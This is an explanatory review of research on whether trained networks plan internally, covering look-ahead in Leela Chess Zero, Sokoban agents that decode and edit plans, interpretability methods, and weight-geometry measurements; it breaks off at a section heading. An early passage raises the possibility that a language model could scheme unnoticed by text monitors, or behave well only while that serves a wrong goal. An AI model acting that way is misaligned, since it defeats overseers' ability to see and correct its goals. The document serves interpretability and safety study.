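# Evidence of internal planning in trained networks, and what the geometry of their weights could add

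## What planning means and where to look for it in a network

Neural networks learn to play games, solve mazes and write verse without anyone programming a method into them. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers until its outputs score well, but doesn't specify how the network should get from input to output. Researchers who study internal planning examine both the behaviour and the inner workings of trained networks to find out whether some of them work out what to do several steps ahead.

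Sokoban, a puzzle game often used to test planning, gives a simple example. The player moves around a small walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built a set of levels where this can happen. One box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target looks like progress but blocks the corridor, so the player has to push that box out of the way first.

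A trained network that avoids the obvious push may have traced the route down the corridor and found that the push would block it. Or it may have learned a rule of thumb from thousands of similar levels not to leave a box in the mouth of a corridor. The moves on the board would look the same in both cases.

Researchers study planning in networks partly for safety reasons. Garriga-Alonso (2023), in *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, worries about AI systems that plan towards long-term goals nobody has identified. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, add that a language model that plans without writing the plan down could scheme unnoticed by anyone monitoring its text. Even close observation of behaviour may not reveal an agent's goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness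 in Language Model Agents* that an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal, and that an agent with the wrong goal may behave well for as long as doing so serves that goal.

### A network with two weights

A network's weights are the numbers that training fixes, and its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights for a particular input. For example, a toy network might decide only whether to push the near box or go round it. Its input $x_1$ is 1 if the push would land the box on a target, and its input $x_2$ is 1 if that target lies in the mouth of a corridor. The network uses its weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ to compute an activation, the score $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and pushes with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

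Let the weights be $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -3$. On an ordinary board, $s$ is 2 and the network pushes with probability 0.88. On the corridor board, $s$ is −1 and the probability drops to 0.27. The weights are the same in both cases, but the activation $s$ changes with the board. The network's policy is the rule that maps a board to action probabilities. This policy usually gets the corridor level right, although it contains nothing that resembles a route.

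Reward is the score that an agent is trained to raise. In the Sokoban version that Bush and colleagues used, the agent loses 0.01 at every step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, and gains 10 once all four boxes are on targets. If the best solution to the corridor level takes 40 steps, it earns 4 + 10 − 0.40 = 13.60. An agent that seals the corridor, places three boxes and wanders until the level times out after 120 steps earns 3 − 1.20 = 1.80.

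Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best one available. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, write it as

$$G(w) = R_{\max} - R(w),$$

where $R(w)$ is the expected total reward with weights $w$ and $R_{\max}$ is the highest value that any setting of the weights can reach or approach. If everything after the first choice goes as well as it can, the toy network's regret on the corridor board is 0.27 × 11.80, or about 3.2.

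A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. At an earlier checkpoint, the toy network might have had $w_2 = 0$. It would then have pushed with probability 0.88 on the corridor board too, for a regret of about 10.4. Language models mostly learn from examples rather than rewards. This training lowers a quantity called the loss, which, like regret, is a function of the weights. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next.

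### Two definitions of planning

Programmers have written planners by hand for decades. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describes the usual parts. A transition model predicts what each action would lead to. The planner uses it to explore many courses of action, ranks them by outcome, and takes the first step of the best one. When the goal is too far away for the search to reach, a value function estimates how promising the last state is. Heuristics save time by ruling out some actions in advance. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, combines a hand-written search of this kind with a neural network.

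The networks discussed here have no such search built in, and a definition of planning that required an explicit world model would rule them out before they were examined. Bush and colleagues therefore allow any method of predicting consequences. They define plans as sequences of potential future actions, and they count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They argue that this stays close to older usage, since classical AI treats planning as a search for actions that lead to a goal, and neuroscientists speak of selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes. The definition covers only planning at the moment of decision, so it excludes an agent that uses a world model to improve its policy during training but then acts without planning.

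Each of the three conditions can fail by itself. A network could represent a route without checking whether it works. It could also represent a good line of play and then not follow it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that roughly this happens in a chess network when learned priors override look-ahead.

Hanna and Ameisen define planning for language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. By their definition, a model plans if it has an internal representation of a later token or concept that causes it to produce that token more than one step later, which they call forward planning, and to write the words in between so that the token fits, which they call backward planning. For example, the right continuation of "Someone who handles financial records is" is "an accountant", and "an" is right only because "accountant" comes next. If a representation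 of "accountant" causes the model to produce both words, the model has planned in their sense.

Their counterexamples show why they want both conditions. The output of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is very predictable, and a researcher could probably decode many upcoming numbers from its activations, but the task requires no planning. A model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent "Austin" as soon as it has processed "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from saying "Austin". But the model would have written "is" anyway, so it didn't choose that word by working backwards from "Austin".

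Both definitions require a causal effect on what the network does, but only the one from Bush and colleagues also requires the network to evaluate alternatives. A model that chooses "accountant" immediately, without comparing it with other words, and then picks the article to match meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition but not Bush and colleagues'. Evaluation seems the hardest condition to demonstrate. If the route decoded from a Sokoban agent improves as the agent computes for longer, the agent may be comparing routes, or it may be filling in a single route gradually.

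### Look-ahead, planning and having a goal

Much of the argument over the evidence depends on distinguishing three things. Planning, in the strict sense, means forming possible sequences of future actions and evaluating their consequences to choose an action. Look-ahead means using a representation of a future move or state to choose the present move, and a single line of future moves is enough. The "accountant" case is look-ahead.

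In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero with the engine's external search switched off. They followed one line of play per position and say they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later reported evidence that the network considers more than one line. This is stronger evidence of planning, though a network can represent two lines without ranking them.

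Having a goal is different again. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes goals as representations that steer behaviour towards an outcome and combine with new knowledge about the world. In the classic test from animal psychology, a rat learns to run to water in a maze, and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat soon stops running to the old place, psychologists take that as evidence of a goal. If it carries on, they attribute the behaviour to habit.

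An agent can pass this test without forming any sequence of actions. On open ground, it only has to keep reducing its distance to the target. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found activations that track the position of a piece of cheese in a maze, and they could partly redirect the agent by editing one of them. So the network has something like a movable internal target, but this doesn't show whether it works out a path to that target. Planning does require a goal, since an agent that ranks consequences needs some standard to rank them by. Hanna and Ameisen criticize most earlier work on language models for looking for signs of a goal and treating them as reasoning about how to reach it.

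### Probes, patching, ablation and steering

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some concept from a network's activations. Linear probes, the most common kind, compute a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer. A flexible probe can learn the task by itself, so researchers compare it with a control. Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, and Jenner and colleagues trained theirs on a copy of Leela with random weights. Success against a good control shows that the information is present in an easily extracted form, but not that the network uses it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) call what a probe finds a "planning-compatible representation" and note that it may have accumulated at a position only because the network attends to an earlier word.

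Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in a particular group of activations. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one important detail, such as a chess position and the same position with a pawn removed. During the run on the original position, the researcher replaces one group of activations with those from the altered position and lets the computation finish. If the output changes sharply, the replaced activations carried information that the network needed and that differed between the two inputs. A more specific difference between the inputs allows a more specific conclusion, so Jenner and colleagues searched for small alterations that changed Leela's top move but barely affected a weaker network. Ma and Rui reserve the term "causally active planning site" for places where a patch redirects the output towards a different rhyme.

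Ablation removes a component by setting its output to zero or to its average value. If performance drops, the network depended on the component in some way. Almost any damage can hurt a network, so the drop is most informative when compared with the effect of removing a similar component that ought not to matter. Even a clear difference between the two doesn't show what the component was contributing.

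Steering adds a vector to a network's activations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. Bush and colleagues took the vector that a probe had learned for a concept such as "the agent will never step here", added it at squares along a short path, and checked whether the agent took a longer path instead. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size. Successful steering shows that the representation can drive behaviour and that the researcher has interpreted it roughly correctly. But a large vector may force the network into states it would never enter on its own, so steering is better evidence when other methods support the same conclusion.

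These methods can succeed on a network that does not plan, such as the toy network. A probe on $s$ would predict fairly well whether the agent will later walk down the corridor, because going round the box leads there. Copying $s = 2$ from the ordinary board into the run on the corridor board would make the network push. Both experiments would succeed even though the network only applies a rule of thumb based on two numbers. The case for planning therefore has to rest on what the activations represent in detail and how they change while the network computes.

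### Activations, circuits and geometry

All four methods usually work on activations, so their results concern particular inputs. The same is true of attribution graphs, which map how interpretable features influenced one another when the network produced a particular output.

A researcher can also read the weights as a circuit. Taufeeque and colleagues examined a Sokoban network's convolution kernels, which are small grids of weights that the network applies at every square. They found kernels that extend a stretch of planned path to the next square, and they compare these to a transition model. Reading the weights this way explains where the activations come from, and the explanation should hold on untested boards. However, it takes a lot of work and depends on someone recognising what the weights do.

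Weight geometry, despite the similar name, is the shape of the loss or regret near the trained weights, meaning how either would change if the weights were slightly different. For the toy network, regret forms a surface above the plane of possible $(w_1, w_2)$ pairs. On the corridor board, only the sum $w_1 + w_2$ enters the score, so (2, −3) and (5, −6) give the same policy, and the surface is level along the line through them. When ordinary boards are included, the surface is no longer level along that line, because $w_1$ acts without $w_2$ on those boards.

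Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, offers ways to measure this kind of freedom in large networks. Its main quantity, the local learning coefficient (LLC), measures how fast the volume of nearly equally good weights shrinks as the allowed difference in loss shrinks. Elliott and colleagues extended the theory from loss to regret, so it applies to agents that learn from reward.

We can measure the geometry of a network's weights without guessing which concepts the network represents, but for the same reason, the measurement doesn't identify what it detects. A higher LLC means a more complex solution, and the added complexity could be a planning circuit or more rules of thumb.

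No published study appears to have measured weight geometry in a network that is known to plan. If researchers have already traced a planning circuit through activations and kernels, we don't yet know whether a geometric measurement would single out the same parts of the network. We also don't know whether geometry could reveal planning earlier in training than probes do. Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million and trained new probes on each, so geometric measurements of those checkpoints could be compared with their probe results.

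The last question is whether geometry could find planning that activation methods miss. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that six standard methods all failed to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, but that breaking the activations down into sparse features, each active on few inputs, revealed a planning circuit. That method also reads activations, so the result shows that some activation methods can miss planning, but not that geometry would find what they miss.

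## The case for planning in activations: a chess network

A chess player can find many moves by general principles, but some make sense only because of what comes later. Leela Chess Zero's policy network, which proposes the engine's moves, often finds such moves without any search. Researchers have traced in some detail how its activations represent the moves that follow.

### The network and its training target

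In normal play, Leela's network gives every legal move a probability, and a separate tree search uses those probabilities to choose which lines to explore. Most of the experiments described here omit the search, so the network processes each position in a single pass through its layers, without playing out any candidate moves. A bot that plays this way on the chess site Lichess has reached ratings above 2600, which Jenner and colleagues place clearly below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

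Leela's network is a transformer, the design that most language models use. It keeps a vector of numbers for each of the 64 squares, as a language model does for each token. Fifteen layers update these vectors. In each layer, 24 attention heads move information between squares, and a feed-forward block then processes each square separately. Jenner and colleagues count 109 million parameters, while *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* gives about 95 million for the same network.

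The network's final step scores a move as $z_{ij} = a_i \cdot b_j$, where the vector $a_i$ comes from the square the piece leaves and $b_j$ from the square it lands on. Any information that affects a move's score must therefore reach one of these two squares by the last layer. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares they involve.

Leela's developers trained this network on the results of tree searches that an earlier Leela network had guided. Such a search typically makes hundreds of trips down the tree of possible moves. At each position, it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

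$$q_a + k\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1 + n_a}.$$

Here $p_a$ is the network's probability for the move, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $n$ is the total count for all moves in that position, $q_a$ is the average evaluation of the positions the move has led to, and $k$ sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. Moves that lead to good positions collect more visits. The network's training target is each move's share of the visits from the position where the search starts, so training rewarded the network for predicting the result of a long search in a single pass. A network could do this by looking ahead internally or by storing the kinds of answers that searches give.

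### Puzzles that call for look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has one winning move and a known best line of at least three moves, counting each player's turn as a move. They kept only the puzzles in which Leela gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50% and a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of them no more than 10%. The weaker network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because without a predictable reply there would be no single future move to look for. This left about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but that are hard for the weaker network.

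Activation patching also needs an altered version of each position. The researchers generated a few hundred candidate alterations per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They measured the effect on the winning move in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a move with probability $p$. An alteration qualified if it cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but lowered the weaker network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. They picked the qualifying alteration that changed the weaker network's output least.

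The reasoning is that shallow rules of thumb should mostly miss such a change, so whatever in Leela responds to it is probably more sophisticated. It could be a representation of a future move, or a more refined pattern that the weaker network is too small to have learned. The filter therefore makes look-ahead more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

### One puzzle, layer by layer

In one of the puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 to give checkmate. The knight move loses a piece unless the rook move follows. If Leela's network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activations should carry information about h4 before the network selects g6.

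The altered version of this position differs only at h6. Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time and measured how far the log odds of the knight move fell. In an early layer, patching h6 lowered the log odds most, as expected from the difference in the input. Patching h4 began to matter in the middle layers, and patching g6 had the largest effect in the late layers.

The same sequence appeared across the dataset. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The strongest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

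Some part of the network has to carry the information from h4 to g6. Of all the attention heads patched individually, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. Each head has 4,096 attention entries, one for each ordered pair of squares, and the network has about 1.5 million in all. Each entry sets how much information flows from one square to the other. Zeroing the single entry in L12H12 that links the third move's landing square to the first move's lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect.

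Other heads seem to compute the consequences of future moves. The researchers identified 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. If the third move brings a rook to h4, the rook heads could pass information from h4 to the squares that a rook there would attack. To test this, the researchers took puzzles with lines longer than three moves and cut the flow of information out of the third move's landing square, but only in heads that matched the moving piece. They kept the link to the square the piece came from, so the network could still represent the move. The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Cutting the same links in heads for other pieces, or cutting links from a random square, had little effect.

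Finally, the researchers trained a probe with the same structure as the calculation inside L12H12. Given the first move's landing square $t_1$, it assigns each square $y$ a probability of being where the third move lands:

$$\Pr(y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\!\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t_1} + c\right),$$

where $h_y$ is the network's vector for square $y$ and training fits $U$, $V$ and $c$. On puzzles held back from training, it named the right square 92% of the time after layer 12. The same probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

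These results are stronger together than separately. White's rook could already move to h4 in the starting position, so the patching result might only show that h4 matters in that position. The probe makes that explanation less likely, because it can pick out the third move's landing square from all 64. The ablations also show that the first move depends on a link from that square and on what the piece would do there. However, the researchers used the puzzle's known solution to choose which squares to examine in each test.

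The choice of puzzles limits how far the findings extend. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. On the remaining 17% of filtered puzzles, the effects were generally much weaker. In head L12H12 the result reversed, and zeroing the other 4,095 entries did more damage than zeroing the one expected to matter. That head may be part of a mechanism for sacrifices.

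The causal evidence also doesn't extend to the opponent's reply. Even when the reply landed on a square of its own, patching that square had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may have been too obvious to matter, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move any worse. They also say they lack a precise account of the algorithm and studied positions chosen for their complexity, in a game that may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

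### Longer lines and competing lines

Cruz grouped the puzzles by where the moves land, using one digit per move and a new digit for each new square. The knight puzzle is a 112 because its first two moves land on g6 and its third on h4. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares. The results for these groups confirmed how specialised L12H12 is. Patching it lowered the log odds by 0.73 in the 112 puzzles, the largest effect of any head on any group of three-move puzzles, while no head had a strong effect in the 123 group.

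To test for longer look-ahead, Cruz used the longer lines in the same dataset and a new set of about 2,200 seven-move puzzles. The effect of patching the fifth move's landing square again depended on the pattern. It was strong for 11223, in which the opponent captures on the square of the solver's third move and the solver then plays elsewhere. It was weaker for 11234 and barely visible for 11233, in which the solver's fifth move lands where the opponent has just moved. L12H12 also carried information from the fifth move to the first in the 11223 puzzles, much as it does from the third move in 112 puzzles.

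The network therefore seems to reuse one mechanism at different depths. We would expect this from a general procedure for following a line, but a detector for "exchange on one square, then move to another" would also work at any depth. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't definitively separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

The evidence for the seventh move is much weaker. The probe for its landing square did only slightly better on the trained network than on a random one, and patching had a small effect. The count includes the opponent's replies and the move under consideration, so the seventh move is only the solver's fourth. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

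Another experiment addresses more directly whether the network compares lines. Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions in which Leela gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves, A and B. In each line, Leela also had to give at least 70% to one reply and at least 70% to one follow-up. The search excluded checkmates and required the first and third moves of both lines to land on four different squares. Only 609 puzzles met all the conditions. The altered boards had to work for both lines, so that a patch would not favour one line just because of how the board had changed.

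Patching the landing square of B's first move consistently raised the odds of A, as expected when two moves compete. Patching the landing square of B's third move often raised the odds of A's first move too, so the network's choice between two immediate moves can depend on what it represents about a later move in the line it rejects. The effects were smaller than in the single-line experiments, and the four groups in the results contained only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

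Even this doesn't show that the network ranks the two lines. Move probabilities add up to one, so anything that weakens B strengthens A. Two separate computations, each supporting its own first move, would give the same result even if neither had access to the other. Cruz found that L12H12 handles the two lines separately in these puzzles, with no significant flow of information between them.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced the attention and feed-forward parts of Leela's network with sparse approximations that are easier to interpret. They also report parallel reasoning, which fits the design of the network's output stage, where each move is scored from its starting and destination squares. If the network supports several moves in parallel and picks the one with the highest score, it compares alternatives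 in a sense. Whether this is planning depends on whether each score reflects the move's consequences. The piece-movement heads are the best evidence that some scores do.

### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves, because they had no way to know which line the network might be following when it failed. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied a particular kind of failure. They used a technique called the logit lens, which removes the contributions of all layers after a chosen point and passes the result to the network's normal output stage. This shows which move the network would play if it stopped there. The moves get better with depth. In the researchers' own tournament, the rating rose from 1117 at layer 11 to 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 for the full network.

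In many puzzles, however, a middle layer ranks the winning move first but the final output doesn't. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same filters as the earlier work, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. They also required the full network to assign a probability above 50% to each of the solver's later moves when its position arises, so the network can follow the winning line after the first move.

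In one example, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check and forcing mate on the next move. Every other move leaves Black losing. The logit lens gives the capture a probability of 88% at layer 12, 31% at layer 13 and 5.8% in the final output, where the top choice is a quiet queen move to c8.

The researchers repeated the earlier tests to check whether look-ahead fails in these positions, and found the same patterns with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large influence, and the probe identified it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In the f1 example, zeroing the single entry in L12H12 cut the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

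They also tested how often the middle layers need this link to find the solution. They used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which the network showed signs of look-ahead and still ranked the winning move first at layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 entry moved the winning move out of first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% when they cut the head's strongest other entry. Information can also travel by other routes, so 29.9% is a lower bound, but in many of the puzzles nobody has shown that the solution came from look-ahead.

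The moves that the network drops have something in common. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87% involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead. To see whether a preference for safety was responsible, the researchers borrowed measures of concepts such as king safety and threats from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine. For each concept $c$ and layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr],$$

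where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the layer's probability for move $m$, $s$ is the current position and $s_m$ is the position after the move. This is how much the layer's choice of moves would change the concept on average. Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king, while late layers put more weight on protecting their own side.

The researchers then steered the network at layer 13 so that it gave less priority to reducing the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, well above what random vectors achieved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose that setting.

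This is good evidence that a learned preference for safety contributes to the failures, but weaker evidence that steering only lets the network play a solution it had already computed. When steered with the same vector, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the vector seems partly to push it towards aggressive moves, which puzzles tend to reward. The vector was also large, at half the length of a typical activation vector. In a further check, a bias towards captures, checks and sacrifices explained some of the effect but not all.

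The training target doesn't explain the failures either. The researchers ran the forgotten puzzles through the search that generates training targets, and the winning move received the most visits in 99.4% of them. If these positions had come up in training, the targets would have favoured the winning move. The researchers suggest that safe play is usually right in ordinary games, and that the network also prefers it in rare positions where it is wrong. In normal use, the engine's search corrects most of these errors. The full engine plays the right move in 99.1% of forgotten puzzles when it searches 2,048 positions.

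These results make it less safe to infer a network's behaviour from its mechanisms, or the reverse. Someone who found the look-ahead mechanism and assumed that it decides Leela's moves would predict the wrong move in thousands of these puzzles. Judging by the moves alone, they might conclude that the network can't find a mate in two, even though one of its middle layers had ranked the right move first.

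The case for look-ahead in this network remains strong, because removing the information about later moves still changes the probabilities even when the network plays something else. Bush and colleagues require plans to influence what an agent does, and the forgotten puzzles show that a plan can influence the network's output without determining its move. Predicting that move also requires knowing what competes with look-ahead in the later layers. In 63.4% of these puzzles, the solution survives the last attention step and is then overridden by the final feed-forward block.

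## The case for planning in activations: Sokoban agents

Leela's network makes one pass through its layers for each chess position. The most closely studied Sokoban agents keep computing from one move to the next, and researchers can make them stand still before they act. Researchers can therefore decode a plan repeatedly as it forms and compare it with what the agent does. In one agent, they have also traced much of the planning to particular weights.

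### A game with irreversible moves

The levels in most of these experiments have an 8×8 playing area. A program generates them at random, so an agent can't rely on memorised solutions. Sokoban is a good test of planning because a wrong push can make a level unsolvable long before the effect becomes apparent. In general, deciding whether a Sokoban level has a solution is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the level.

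In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained agents on such levels with model-free reinforcement learning. The agents learned from reward, and neither their design nor their training required a model that predicts the next board. Their networks used only general-purpose parts, whereas earlier researchers had built in the structure of a planning algorithm, such as a search tree.

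They called their design the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Each ConvLSTM layer stores 32 channels, which are grids with one number for every square of the board, and updates them with convolution kernels. The version that later researchers studied, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. If $f$ is one run through the three layers, $x_t$ is the board at step $t$ and $s_t$ is the stored state, then

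$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, x_t), x_t), x_t).$$

The recurrent network applies the same weights in every tick, and its state carries over to the next step, so a computation can continue while the agent moves. A small final network turns the state into probabilities for the four possible moves.

Guez and colleagues tested whether the agent behaved as a planner should, without looking inside it. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of the test levels, compared with 84% for an agent that uses a built-in model to simulate possible futures. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When they made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of harder levels, it solved about 5% more of them.

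The high success rate is weak evidence of planning, because a network with an ordinary image-recognition design and no memory between moves solved 96% of the same test levels. The benefit from standing still is better evidence, because the board doesn't change during those steps and any improvement must come from more computation on the same input. But we can't tell from this experiment what the agent is computing.

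### A route made of arrows

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) agent and looked for two concepts at each square of the board. One is whether the agent will later step onto the square and, if so, from which direction. The other is whether it will later push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction. Each concept has five possible values: the four directions and "never". The correct values depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers could assign them only after the episode ended.

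Their simplest probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores at a square. With just 160 weights, such a probe can do little of the work of finding a route itself. Most squares have the value "never", so a probe could reach high accuracy by always predicting "never". The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which measures how well a probe finds the cases of each value without false alarms and counts all five values equally.

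Probes trained on the agent's activations did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Letting the probes use the surrounding 3×3 patch of squares helped considerably on the raw board but hardly at all on the activations. The agent had evidently already brought the relevant information from elsewhere on the board into its activations for each square.

When the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Early in an episode, pieces of route appeared next to boxes and targets and grew towards each other, often several at once. The researchers also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The decoded plan's score rose over those ticks, meaning that the arrows more closely matched what the agent later did.

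The extra time helped the agent on corridor levels, where the obvious push seals off another box and target. The agent solved at least half of the levels with two-square corridors without any forced waiting, but needed three steps of waiting to do as well with 14-square corridors. In the longest corridors, the decoded path grew backwards from the far box. Once the path reached the entrance, the agent changed its plan for the near box and pushed that box out of the way.

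A rule of thumb about corridor entrances wouldn't obviously take longer to apply when the corridor is longer. But any signal that had to travel from the far end would take longer to arrive, even if it carried no route. The decoded arrows make the route explanation more convincing because they show a path reaching the entrance just before the decision changes.

The researchers also tried boards unlike any in training. When there was no player on the board, the agent's activations still contained routes from boxes to targets, although in some of these levels the routes later faded. When a new wall blocked a planned route, another route replaced it. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the plan changed in some cases but not in others. These are selected examples rather than success rates, but they are hard to explain if the arrows only record moves that usually follow a familiar board.

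### Editing the arrows

For their steering experiments, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short way and a long way to the same goal. In 200 of them the agent could walk either way to the boxes, and in another 200 it could push a box either way to a target. Left alone, it took the short way. The researchers edited the activations $g_{x,y}$ at chosen squares:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the vector that the probe had learned for the value $k$. They added "never" along the short way at every step. At the start of the long way, they also added the direction that would lead the agent or box along it, until the agent had made that move.

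With edits to layer 3, the agent solved 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the pushing levels by the longer route. Random vectors of similar size achieved 27.8% and 4.1%. The random results for walking varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points across five sets of vectors, so some random vectors must have worked quite often. With only two routes available, almost anything that disrupts the shorter one may send the agent along the other. The pushing result at layer 3 is harder to explain this way. At layer 1, the gap for pushing was much smaller, with 56.2% for the edits and 31.5% for random vectors.

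Another experiment gives better evidence that the arrows work together as a plan. The researchers made 200 corridor levels that the agent never solved without extra time. In each, they added one arrow at the entrance, indicating that the agent would step into the corridor there. Normally, this part of the path would appear only after the route had grown back from the far end. When they added the arrow to layer 2, the agent solved many of the levels. The arrow did not directly represent anything about the near box, but the agent now pushed that box aside, changing one decision to fit a later part of the plan.

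At layer 2, adding an arrow for the near box itself worked no better than adding a random vector, but at layer 3 it worked well. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent detects conflicts between its own path and the boxes' routes in or just after layer 2, then updates the boxes' routes in layer 3. They also measured the representations at earlier checkpoints and found that the representations formed at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from waiting.

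### Fifty steps ahead, and walking in circles

Handmade levels make it easy to see what an edit should do, but they may be unusually simple. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another DRC(3,3), with 1.29 million parameters, and tested it on standard levels. Their probe correctly predicted the directions of at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance, which is longer than the median solution in the training levels (30 steps).

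They also used a more precise edit. If $h$ is the vector of activations and $p$ is the probe's vector for a direction, they replaced $h$ with

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\max(0,\;\alpha - h\cdot p).$$

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's score for that direction to at least $\alpha$. The researchers also set the scores for the other directions to zero. Changing a box's direction at random succeeded 49.3% of the time. In many of the failures, the new push would have left a box stuck, and the agent tended to avoid such pushes even after the edit. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious dead end, the success rate rose to 82.5%.

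For the agent's own direction, the figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%. The agent's path seems to depend largely on where the boxes have to go. Even with box directions, the agent usually replaced a bad plan with a better one once the researchers stopped editing the bad plan into the activations. This strengthens the case for planning in one respect, because a fixed sequence of moves wouldn't repair itself. It also shows that the edited arrow was only part of what the agent used.

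The agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduced its reward by 0.1. Most of these cycles began in the first five steps of a level, when a wrong push could do the most damage. The decoded plan was worse than usual at the start of a cycle, with an F1 score of 51% compared with 68% at similar times in other episodes. It also improved faster during the cycle, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60.

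If the agent walks in circles to gain time, waiting should work just as well. Forcing it to stand still for the first six steps removed about 75% of the early cycles. The researchers also replaced individual cycles with the same number of waiting steps, and in at least 60% of levels the agent then made the same moves for at least 30 steps. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post by the team, describes the network as finding the solution during the thinking time and then carrying it out immediately.

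Finally, they trained new agents that could do nothing for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agents did nothing, while the total number of steps they spent waiting or going in circles stayed roughly the same. Training therefore seems to reward delay, but this doesn't mean that the agent tracks how good its plan is and decides to wait. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle did only modestly better than always predicting a cycle.

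In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues were confident that the agent had a plan. They also reported, with low confidence, that it did not search by comparing several plans. They had seen one plan replace another, but had found no sign that the agent held several plans at once or assigned a value to each. Their later work on the weights found some of this missing evidence.

### Path channels

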